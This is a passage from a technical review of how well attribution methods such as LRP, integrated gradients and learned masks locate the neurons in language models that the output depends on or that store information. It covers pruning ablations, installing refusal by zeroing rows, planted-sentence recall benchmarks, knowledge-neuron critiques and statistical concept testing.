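| Ranking | 5% zeroed | 10% zeroed | 20% zeroed | 30% zeroed |
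|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 40,100 | 420,000 | 762,286 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 2,190,000 | 892,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 20,000 | 149,000 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 8,689 | 42,800 | 139,874 |
| LRP | 71.3 | 219 | 340 | 830.4 |
| IG | 13.3 | 18.3 | 39.0 | 97.8 |
| Combined | 12.6 | 16.2 | 30.0 | 66.1 |

A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. LLaMA-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above that is worse than choosing tokens uniformly at random. The differences among the four non-attribution rankings at 30% are therefore between models that no longer predict text usefully. LRP and IG clearly did much better than all four.

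Even so, 830 is a very poor perplexity, and LRP did about as badly as random selection on eight standard accuracy tests, despite its far lower perplexity. The intact model averaged 67.1%. With 10% of rows zeroed, accuracy was 58.4% for IG and 58.0% for the combined ranking, but only 32.5% for LRP, close to the 31.3% for random rows. With 30% zeroed, accuracy was 29.2% for LRP, slightly below the 31.6% for random rows.

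The order of LRP and IG changed with the model. These are the perplexities with the lowest-ranked 30% zeroed:

| Model | LRP | IG | Combined | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 288 | 603 | 149 | 93,828 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 599 | 993 | 120 | 48,289 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 830 | 98 | 66 | 139,874 |
| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 229 | 187 | 65,913 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 514 | 135 | 141 | 316,743 |

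The result also depends on the percentage zeroed. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10% by mean activation or by Wanda left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while zeroing the lowest 10% by LRP raised it to 36.3 and by IG to 57.1. The simpler methods, which presumably found rows that produce almost nothing, are therefore better than attribution for pruning only a tenth of that model.

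The highest-first curves matter more for localization, but they are less informative. Zeroing the top 5% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity to 611,000 for LRP, 653,000 for IG and 715,000 for mean activation, against 101 for random rows. All three methods found rows that the model cannot function without, but the test could not distinguish between the methods because all the damaged models were already useless. The smallest step, 5%, zeroes about 69,000 rows, so testing a list of twenty neurons would require much smaller steps.

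### LRP loses to its own control

Eswar and colleagues also ran layer-matched controls on two of the models. Again, the figures are perplexities with 30% of rows zeroed, lowest-first.

| Model | LRP's rows | Random rows matched to LRP | IG's rows | Random rows matched to IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 830 | 459 | 98 | 1,301 |
| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 | 229 | 3,239 |

For IG, both the number of rows taken from each layer and the choice of rows within each layer affect perplexity. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, taking random rows in IG's per-layer proportions lowers perplexity from 762,286 to 1,301, and using the rows IG selects lowers it further to 98.

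LRP's rows do worse than random rows from the same layers. Its advantage over the random ranking could therefore come entirely from how many rows it takes from each layer. This test gives no evidence that LRP distinguishes dispensable rows from necessary ones within a layer. The paper does not address this result because it compares the controls with the combined ranking, which does much better than they do.

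The evidence is too weak to conclude that LRP picks rows worse than chance, because the paper gives one figure for each control, without the spread across random draws, and random rows can vary a lot. At the 5% step in LLaMA-3.1-8B, random rows gave a perplexity of 5,647 in the lowest-first test and 101 in the highest-first test, even though each figure averages three random rankings. The comparison also covers only the bottom of LRP's ranking. Still, anyone who uses LRP to choose rows for pruning should run this control first and probably rank rows within each layer instead of across the whole model.

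Another control supports the same conclusion. Eswar and colleagues shuffled IG's ranks at random before averaging them with LRP's, which should have added only noise. But perplexity fell from 830 with LRP alone to 119 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and from 724 to 276 in Qwen3-8B. Perhaps LRP ranks a few indispensable rows near the bottom, and adding noise happens to spare some of them. Averaging with IG's unshuffled ranks did better still in both models, so IG's ranks do contribute something.

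The paper also claims that rows on which LRP and IG disagree carry more causal information than rows on which they agree. As evidence, it reports that the rows LRP ranks in the bottom 30% and IG does not gave a perplexity of 28.0 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 66.1 for the combined ranking. But the paper doesn't say that the two sets are the same size. From the reported overlap between the methods, LRP's exclusive rows should make up only about 10% of the model. The combined ranking gives a perplexity of 16.2 at 10%, so the claim would fail if sets of equal size were compared.

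### A stable ranking can be wrong

Testing reproducibility takes less work than ablation. A researcher may feel safe trusting a method that ranks units in nearly the same order on different samples of text. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 passages with rankings from all 128, again in LLaMA-3.1-8B. A rank correlation of 1 means that the order didn't change.

| Ranking | Rank correlation | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed |
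|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most stable rankings did by far the most damage. Wanda's ranking is stable because half of its score is the size of the weights, which doesn't depend on the text. A ranking that ignored the text entirely would be perfectly stable. More data made Wanda's results worse, raising perplexity from 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128, while LRP and IG improved.

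Checking whether a ranking is reproducible can't show that it is correct, but it is still useful for ruling out unreliable rankings. Mishra's rankings of single neurons, for example, barely agreed between two halves of the data, so they can't be relied on.

### Installing refusal by deleting rows

Besides general language ability, Eswar and colleagues tried to isolate one specific behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, in four models tuned to follow instructions. They computed relevance for the average score of words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average score of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". Rows with negative relevance for this difference push the model towards compliance.

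They computed relevance on 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Within each layer, they ranked the rows by how strongly each row promoted compliance on the harmful prompts, then subtracted its corresponding rank on the harmless prompts and a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text. They then zeroed the rows at the top of the list. For each case, they tried about 36 combinations of penalty and list length and reported the one with the most refusals, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts.

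In LLaMA-3.1-8B, LRP's rows beat layer-matched random rows for all five kinds of harmful request. The control figures are averages over three random selections.

| Kind of request | Rows zeroed | Refusals, LRP's rows | Refusals, matched random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

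The intact model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, so the rows LRP selected increased refusals, and the control shows that the layers containing those rows can't explain the increase on their own. This is much stronger evidence for LRP than the pruning results.

The control isn't entirely fair. LRP's list avoids rows that the model needs for ordinary text, but the random rows can include them. In a separate run, zeroing 2% of rows at random left the model with a perplexity of 32 and unable to solve any of the test's grade-school maths problems. Zeroing LRP's hate list, which was the same size, left perplexity at 13. A model that can barely write also can't refuse properly, so part of the gap may come from the penalty on rows needed for ordinary text. Random rows chosen to damage ordinary text as much as LRP's list does would make a stronger control.

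Even the best edits damaged the model's other behaviour. LRP's hate edit cut accuracy on the maths problems from 51% to about 29%, and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound harmful from about 30% to 78%. The medical and legal edits left the model unable to do the maths problems.

IG installed refusal about as well as LRP in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and usually better in the two smaller models, but the two methods chose largely different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method and found that only 3–6% of the rows in the combined set were on both lists. This means that roughly 6–11% of each list also appeared on the other, compared with about 1% expected for random lists of that size.

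So more than one list of neurons can pass an ablation test. The two redundant neurons in the earlier example posed the same problem. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that their rows are sufficient to change the behaviour, not that they are necessary. The test also doesn't show that the rows store anything about refusal. Showing that would take a different kind of experiment, such as planting information in known weights and then looking for it.

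### Damage from unfamiliar states

Ablation can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so the output may collapse whether or not the removed units carried relevant information. Sun and colleagues' test of very large activations is a clear example, since setting them to zero caused damage that replacing them with their averages did not.

Some researchers who study input features deal with this by removing the features and retraining the network before measuring its accuracy. Retraining is less helpful for hidden neurons because the network can learn the class again with other neurons. The result would then show whether the class is learnable without the listed neurons, not whether the original network used them.

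Eswar and colleagues give four replies to the objection. They argue that the lowest-first and highest-first tests zero the same number of rows, so subtracting one perplexity from the other cancels any general disruption. They add that zeroing random rows shows how much damage zeroing causes regardless of which rows are chosen, that layer-matched controls account for differences between layers, and that the refusal edits leave ordinary text prediction largely intact.

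The paper's own data undercut the cancellation argument. In a random ranking, the "lowest" and "highest" rows are both random samples, so zeroing either set should give similar perplexities, with a difference near zero. In Gemma-3-12B with 30% of rows zeroed, the difference was about −3 billion, compared with 2.4 million for LRP in the same model. Zeroing equal numbers of rows can disrupt the model by different amounts, especially when some rows have far larger outputs than others.

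The refusal edits are better evidence against general breakdown, which rarely produces a specific new behaviour. After the hate and crime edits, the model still predicted ordinary text well. The loss of maths ability shows that the edits did some general damage, but that damage can't easily explain why the model refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones.

Whether the disruption from zeroing activations matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is to find out what information a network uses, it is safer to repeat the test with average activations instead of zeros and see whether the result holds. But a test meant to predict the effect of permanently zeroing some weights should include the disruption, because it will also occur in the edited network.

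### Randomization checks

Before anyone ran audits like this one, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a separate check, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks.

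Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. IG's results were mixed. On a photo of a bird, the outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same sudden loss of correlation for IG. The outline survives because IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and that difference does not depend on the weights.

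The randomization check also works for hidden neurons if the researcher randomizes only the layers above them. Randomizing the neurons' own layer would replace them with different units, so comparing their scores before and after would be meaningless. Ranking by mean activation would fail this version of the check because the scores don't depend on later layers. LRP with the basic rule and IG with a zero baseline both multiply by the activation, so their absolute scores would probably look more stable than their signed scores, as with pixels. A list built from absolute scores may therefore partly reflect which neurons were active.

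#### Why some LRP rules ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that many LRP variants fail for a mathematical reason. Under the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0, the matrix that carries relevance down to the next layer has no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and uses the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

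If all the relevance starts on the first output neuron, (1, 0), it becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one step, and if it all starts on the second, (0, 1), it becomes (0.4, 0.6). After five steps, the results are about (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), so the choice of output neuron barely affects them.

They proved that a product of infinitely many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The proof assumes that the matrices settle towards a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Once the product is close to rank 1, the layers nearest the output can change the heatmap's scale but not its pattern. In VGG-16, the rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Convergence to rank 1 may also explain the similar zebra and elephant heatmaps that Gu and colleagues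 saw, at least for rules that keep only positive contributions.

The theorem doesn't cover alpha 2 with beta 1, which allows negative entries, but Sixt and colleagues found that this setting also converged in practice. The basic rule avoids this convergence because it equals gradient times activation in a ReLU network without biases, and gradients don't converge in this way. IG avoids it for the same reason, and so does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

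For hidden neurons, the problem gets worse with distance from the output. Scores one or two layers below the output have passed through only one or two matrices and can still differ clearly between classes, as they do after one step in the example. Scores in early layers have the same problem as pixel scores. A simple test is to compute the neuron scores for two unrelated classes on the same image. If the rankings are almost the same, the list isn't specific to either class.

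#### The dispute over the checks

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images, which raises doubts about how much the checks prove. Its experiments used networks trained on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one. It highlighted the correct object, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network.

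In reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2022) criticizes the use of such checks to evaluate explanations. One weakness is that they are too easy to pass. A method that returned new random noise each time would pass, because its heatmaps would always change. The checks can also wrongly reject a faithful method. When a researcher randomizes only the upper layers, the lower layers compute the same activations as before, and strongly active units are still likely to have a large effect on the layers above. A faithful method's scores should therefore stay partly the same, which would fail a check that demands complete change.

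These objections apply at least as strongly to hidden neurons, whose activations stay fixed during the test. A ranking that doesn't change at all can't depend on the layers above, but if it does change, the researcher still has to use ablation to check whether it's right.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods with two properties can't answer certain questions. One property is completeness, for a single baseline or an average over several. The other is linearity, which means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. IG has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features.

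Suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to tell whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases slightly. Let $p$ be the probability that their test correctly identifies a rising model, in the worst case over all such models, and $q$ the same for a falling model. The theorem says that

$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves $p = q = 0.5$, and no test based on the score is guaranteed to do better. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as "sensitive" and "insensitive".

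Two models can have the same attribution score for a feature even if one's output is rising near the input and the other's is falling. With a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. The score is therefore 1 for a model whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1. It is also 1 for a model whose output starts at 0, climbs to 1.1 at an input of 0.9, and is falling when it passes through 1 at an input of 1.

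The proof assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the small interval, which leaves room to bend the function between the interval and the baseline. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with such bends, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

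*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of models that perform equally well but yield different feature rankings. The result matters for claims about what any good model must rely on, but much less for editing a single trained network.

Neither result rules out using IG to find neurons worth ablating. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns small intervals that exclude the baseline, so it doesn't apply to zeroing a neuron, which moves the neuron all the way to a zero baseline. The one-neuron version of IG gives the exact effect of that ablation, though the whole-layer version may not. The theorem mostly doesn't cover LRP either, because LRP scores depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

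Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model to answer it. They prove that evaluating the model at enough random points will reveal any local effect of a feature above a chosen size, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate. In their example, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model reacts to ten watermark pixels.

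Testing a finished list takes far less computation, since one run with the listed neurons ablated gives the exact effect on one input. The attribution scores are used only to choose which neurons to test, so flaws in the scores can't make the measured effect wrong. They can still leave important neurons off the list, and ablating the listed neurons won't reveal which ones are missing.

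## Testing whether the listed neurons hold the information

Ablation can show that an output depends on a neuron, but the neuron may only pass on information that other weights store. Suppose a neuron in a language model activates on "the capital of Ireland" and adds 1 to a "Dublin" entry in the residual stream. A neuron in a later layer reads that entry and raises the score of the word "Dublin" by 1. Setting either neuron to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so ablating either has the same effect on the score. But only the first neuron's weights link Ireland to Dublin. Deleting the second neuron still leaves the answer in the residual stream, where a probe could read it and other neurons could use it.

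A neuron can also affect many items at once. One that raises the score of every capital city whenever a prompt asks for a capital would pass an ablation test for Dublin, Paris and Rome. Ablating it while testing other facts would reveal this, just as trying other prompts with the answer "Dublin" would reveal that the relay neuron isn't specific to capitals. But researchers can't run every such comparison, and they don't know in advance where an ordinary model stores a fact, so they have no correct list to check the listed neurons against.

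### Planting a sentence in known weights

Chang and colleagues trained new information into weights they had chosen, so they knew which weights a localization method should find. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four language models trained on older data. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% of the feed-forward value vectors at random across all layers, and trained only those vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. They stopped when the loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for each correct token.

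Restoring the original vectors would remove the sentence, so these weights store it in the sense defined earlier. Each localization method then selected 1% of the neurons in every layer. A method's recall is the percentage of planted neurons it selected, and random selection gives 1% on average.

IG was one of five methods in the comparison. For IG, Chang and colleagues scaled all the activations in a layer together, using code that closely follows the open-source replication of Dai and colleagues' work. This supports the earlier inference, from running times, that published knowledge-neuron code uses one path per layer. Another method, Zero-Out, ablates each neuron separately and records the rise in loss. Activations, the simplest method, multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.

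The other two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on pruning. They multiply each neuron's activation by a mask value between 0 and 1 and train the mask values while the model's weights stay frozen. Training minimizes

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \sum_l \mathcal{R}(m^l)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss on the sentence, $m^l$ contains the mask values for layer $l$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty for keeping neurons switched on, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The neurons that keep high mask values go on the list. Slimming leaves many values between 0 and 1, while Hard Concrete pushes them towards one end or the other. The table shows the recall of each method.

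| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Slimming | 48.1% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| Zero-Out | 24.9% | 4.1% | 10.6% | too costly |
| IG | 20.5% | 4.3% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Activations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

IG does 4 to 20 times better than chance, so its scores contain some information about location, but most of the neurons on each list are still wrong. In GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 feed-forward neurons (48 layers of 6,400), IG finds only about 132 of the 3,072 planted ones. Its list also has 3,072 neurons, so about 96% of them are false positives.

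Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing a neuron, yet it misses three-quarters of the planted neurons in GPT-2 small and 96% in GPT-2 XL. IG's poor results therefore can't come mainly from estimating ablation effects badly. Reciting a new sentence also depends on neurons that already handled grammar and common phrases before the planting. Ablating them raises the loss too, although they store nothing specific to the sentence.

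Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they learn which neurons to switch off together. The masks are also faster to compute. For one passage in Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete took about a minute on one graphics card, IG took 43 minutes, and Zero-Out 8.5 hours.

Listing more neurons raises IG's recall in the small model, but not by much in the larger ones. With 5% of neurons listed, IG's recall is 49.9% in GPT-2 small and 13.3% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 87.4% and 48.1% for Hard Concrete.

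Recall also rises when the information is more concentrated. In a second version of the test, the researchers planted each sentence in only 0.1% of the vectors and used each method to select 0.1% of the neurons. IG's recall was 53.5% in GPT-2 small, 13.8% in GPT-2 XL, 18.0% in Pythia-2.8B and 29.3% in Pythia-6.9B. The figure for GPT-2 small barely changed when they chose different random vectors (54.0%) or roughly doubled the number of sentences (53.3%).

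Activations did better than IG in both Pythia models in this second version, with 21.6% and 34.0%. One possible reason is that the planting made the value vectors longer, since Activations multiplies by their length. If so, the advantage may come from the planting procedure and might disappear for information learned in ordinary training.

### How planted information differs from learned information

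The planting changed only value vectors and used one sentence repeatedly, whereas ordinary training adjusts all of a model's weights on a huge number of documents. It therefore can't test whether a method finds information that attention layers or key vectors help to store. The main test also doesn't measure whether a method picks the right layers, because every method had to select the same percentage of each layer. Recall was lower overall when the methods could select freely across layers.

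Some of the planted vectors may not store anything. The training gradient for value vector $v_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t m_{i,t}\, g_t$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at position $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. A neuron that stays close to zero throughout the sentence gives its value vector almost no training signal, but the answer key still includes it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that not every trained vector necessarily contributes. This limits the recall that any method could reach, but it can't explain IG's result in GPT-2 small, where Hard Concrete's longer list contains 87.4% of the planted neurons.

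They also distinguish memorizing a passage word for word from knowing a fact, which can be worded in many ways. A planted sentence has one wording and a small, fixed set of weights, so it is probably easier to locate than a fact. But its random placement could make it harder to find than learned information if ordinary training groups related information together. The recall figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how much of a real fact IG would find.

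### Deleting memorized passages

The second benchmark uses text that models memorized in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, quotations, computer code and contact details. The model gets the opening of a passage and has to continue it. For each passage, the researchers set the listed neurons to zero and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on that passage and on the other memorized passages. They excluded the lowest layer because ablating it damages all memorized text.

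The table shows the losses when each method names 0.5% of the neurons in every other layer.

| Model | IG: target passage | IG: other passages | Hard Concrete: target passage | Hard Concrete: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8 | 3.4 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 30.3 | 2.1 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 4.9 | 57.7 | 14.7 |

Removing the same number of random neurons from each layer lowered either measure by at most 0.5 points, so both methods do far better than this layer-matched control. Removing the neurons IG picked out also did little harm to general text prediction, raising perplexity by 0.05 to 0.37 from starting values between 10 and 16.

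IG's lists erase less of the target than Hard Concrete's, so comparing lists that erase similar amounts is a fairer test of IG's apparent advantage in specificity. Hard Concrete's lists of only 0.1% of neurons lowered the score by 29.0 points on the target and 3.7 on other passages in Pythia-2.8B, and by 29.2 and 3.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Compared with IG's lists, which were five times as long, they were somewhat less specific in the smaller model and slightly more specific in the larger one.

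Every method that erased a passage also did some damage to the others, sometimes most to related passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also erased parts of other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. The method may be failing to separate neurons that belong to different passages, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them. Chang and colleagues note that famous quotations from different works often appear on the same web pages. A model might therefore store them together, in which case no list of neurons could isolate one passage.

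Memorized passages also seem to be spread over many layers. The researchers used IG's scores to choose about 300 neurons to remove from GPT-2 XL, either spread over 47 layers or all from one layer. Removing neurons from many layers erased much more of the target passage than removing them from one layer. The only exception was a layer near the bottom of the model, where removing 300 neurons also erased much of the other passages.

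This benchmark relies on ablation, so it measures whether the output uses the neurons rather than whether they store the information. Chang and colleagues report that their two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, but there are exceptions. A method can be better at finding neurons the output needs and still be worse at finding where information was planted. In Pythia-6.9B, Activations found more of the planted neurons than IG when the planting was concentrated, but ablating the neurons IG picked erased more of a memorized passage (32.3 points, against 26.8 for Activations).

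### The case against knowledge neurons

According to the knowledge neuron thesis, a model stores facts in its feed-forward weights and recalls them much like a key-value memory. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this "at best, an oversimplification". They applied Dai and colleagues' search, with the same cut-offs, to the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones.

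Researchers searched BERT for neurons responsible for 283 combinations of a determiner such as "this" or "these" with a noun, placing each combination in 1,000 sentences. The search listed one neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It listed another for every combination with "these" or "those". The first neuron was never listed for plural combinations, nor the second for singular ones. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words outside the search, such as "both" and "several".

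Grammar is about as localized as facts by Dai and colleagues' measures. Niu and colleagues had to require that a neuron recur on 62–78% of prompts for six sets of grammar examples, and on 52–81% for six types of fact, to get lists of two to five neurons. Both the grammar neurons and the fact neurons were in the model's top layers.

The plural neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly, though. Setting it to zero also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it is more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

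Setting the neurons to zero also rarely changed the model's choice of word. The largest effect was in one set where the share of correct forms BERT chose fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues cite tests on factual knowledge in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, an editing method that changes feed-forward weights instead of activations. After ROME changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. In another example, ROME changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that a change to real knowledge should also hold when someone reverses the statement or uses a synonym. They describe what the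 feed-forward layers store as patterns of "token expression".

Some of these results are stronger evidence against storage than others. The grammar experiment shows that finding a short, consistent list of neurons isn't evidence of factual knowledge in particular. It doesn't rule out that feed-forward neurons store facts, because they could store both facts and grammar.

The small effect on the model's choices is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to edit a fact, since it means the listed neurons aren't enough. But the search adjusts its cut-off until it lists only two to five neurons. If a model stored a fact in fifty neurons, zeroing five of them might not change the answer, even though all five stored part of the fact.

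The argument about reversal and synonyms depends partly on the meaning of "knowledge". A model that can give someone's phone number from their name has stored private information, whether or not it can give the name from the number. Anyone trying to remove that information needs to know whether an edit to one wording also covers the others. Whether the information meets a philosophical definition of knowledge matters little for this purpose.

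### Neurons that depend on the wording

Chen and colleagues had found that different wordings of a fact often led to different lists of neurons. To test whether the listed neurons hold the fact, they tried to erase it by setting those neurons' weights to zero, then tested the model on the other wordings. They again used the consistency score to divide facts into consistent and inconsistent ones, with a threshold of 0.1. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

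| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | from one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | from all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | from one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | from all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons listed for one wording barely affected answers to the other wordings. Erasing those listed for every wording had more effect, but doubled perplexity and damaged answers to unrelated questions. In GPT-2, doing so likewise raised the score on other wordings from 0.09 to 0.60 and roughly tripled perplexity. Even on the original wording, LLaMA3-8B's scores never exceeded 0.36, so the lists often miss something the model can use instead.

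Chen and colleagues take this as further evidence that such lists are specific to a wording, and propose that attention selects which neurons express the answer. When they reduced the unusually high attention scores for a question, activations fell in its knowledge neurons but changed little in random neurons and in neurons listed for other wordings. This shows that the knowledge neurons' activation depends on attention, but it doesn't rule out that attention layers also store part of the fact.

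They also chose neurons with their compromise score, which favours neurons that score highly on all wordings. Erasing inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B this way scored 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 on unrelated questions, and perplexity rose by only 9%. Some neurons therefore seem to matter across wordings even for facts classed as inconsistent, and a search that handles each wording separately can miss them.

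There is still a reasonable case for a weaker claim, that information about a fact is concentrated in certain neurons. IG finds planted neurons well above chance, and removing the neurons it selects harms a memorized passage much more than other passages. Niu and colleagues describe the neurons they found as places where information is highly concentrated, though they add that the rest of the model makes the final decision. If a model stored a fact several times because it appeared in many documents, it would also be unsurprising for different wordings to involve different neurons. Chen and colleagues keep the idea of knowledge neurons and drop only the assumption that each fact has one fixed set. The evidence is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that two to five neurons hold a fact and that erasing them removes it.

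### Testing concepts with a known answer

Chang and colleagues didn't include LRP, so their planted sentences give no evidence about how well LRP finds stored information. The closest test is in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (October 2026), which compares rankings from concept relevance propagation (CRP) with a new statistical procedure on a hand-built network where the role of every unit is known. No one trained information into this network, so the comparison tests whether the methods find units that are useful and used, rather than weights that store something.

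The procedure, called CUTTIE, looks for groups of units that carry information about the correct answer beyond what the rest of their layer provides. For a group $C$, it tests the hypothesis

$$Y \perp S_C \mid S_{\text{rest}}$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $S_C$ contains the scores of the units in the group, and $S_{\text{rest}}$ contains those of the other units in the layer. The hypothesis states that once the other scores are known, the group's scores add no information about the answer. To test it, CUTTIE predicts both $Y$ and $S_C$ from the other scores and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It rejects the hypothesis if they are.

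A layer has many possible groups, and testing all of them would produce false positives by chance. CUTTIE therefore arranges the units in a tree, with correlated units close together, and starts with the whole layer. It splits a group and tests the parts only if it has rejected the hypothesis for that group. Smaller groups face a stricter threshold. With $M$ units in the layer, $|C|$ in the group and a p-value of $p_C$, the requirement is

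$$p_C \cdot \frac{M}{|C|} \le 0.05$$

If the individual tests are valid, this keeps the chance of even one false positive in the layer at or below 5%.

The scores can be activations or CRP relevance. With activations, CUTTIE finds units that carry information, whether or not the network uses it. With CRP relevance, it looks for units whose information the network also uses.

The hand-built network takes random DNA sequences as input, some of which contain short patterns called motifs. Each of its 32 units detects one motif. The units fall into four groups of eight, and the table shows which groups each version of CUTTIE should find.

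| Units | Motif affects the correct answer | Network uses the unit | Expected with activations | Expected with CRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and used | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Real but unused | yes | no | yes | no |
| Shortcut | no | yes | no | no |
| Null | no | no | no | no |

With enough data, CUTTIE found nearly all the expected units and kept its false-positive rate close to 5%. The eight units with the highest average CRP relevance included only about half of the real and used units, and at least one wrong unit in almost every run. More data didn't help, because the real and shortcut units contribute equally to the network's output and so have the same expected relevance.

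CRP was right about what the network uses. It gave zero relevance to every unused unit, and the shortcut units do contribute to the output. But a ranking by relevance can't distinguish a useful concept from a misleading one that the network relies on just as much. The network was also an easy case for LRP, because when only one weighted sum separates a unit from the output, the basic rule gives that unit's exact contribution. The result is therefore weak evidence about relevance scores in the early layers of a deep network.

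CUTTIE also made redundant units easier to find. When the researchers made pairs of motifs occur together most of the time, each unit added little beyond its partner, and tests of single units needed at least 2,000 sequences to detect them reliably. CUTTIE could identify the pair as a group with only a few hundred. This helps someone who plans to delete a concept, because single-unit tests on that few sequences could miss both units.

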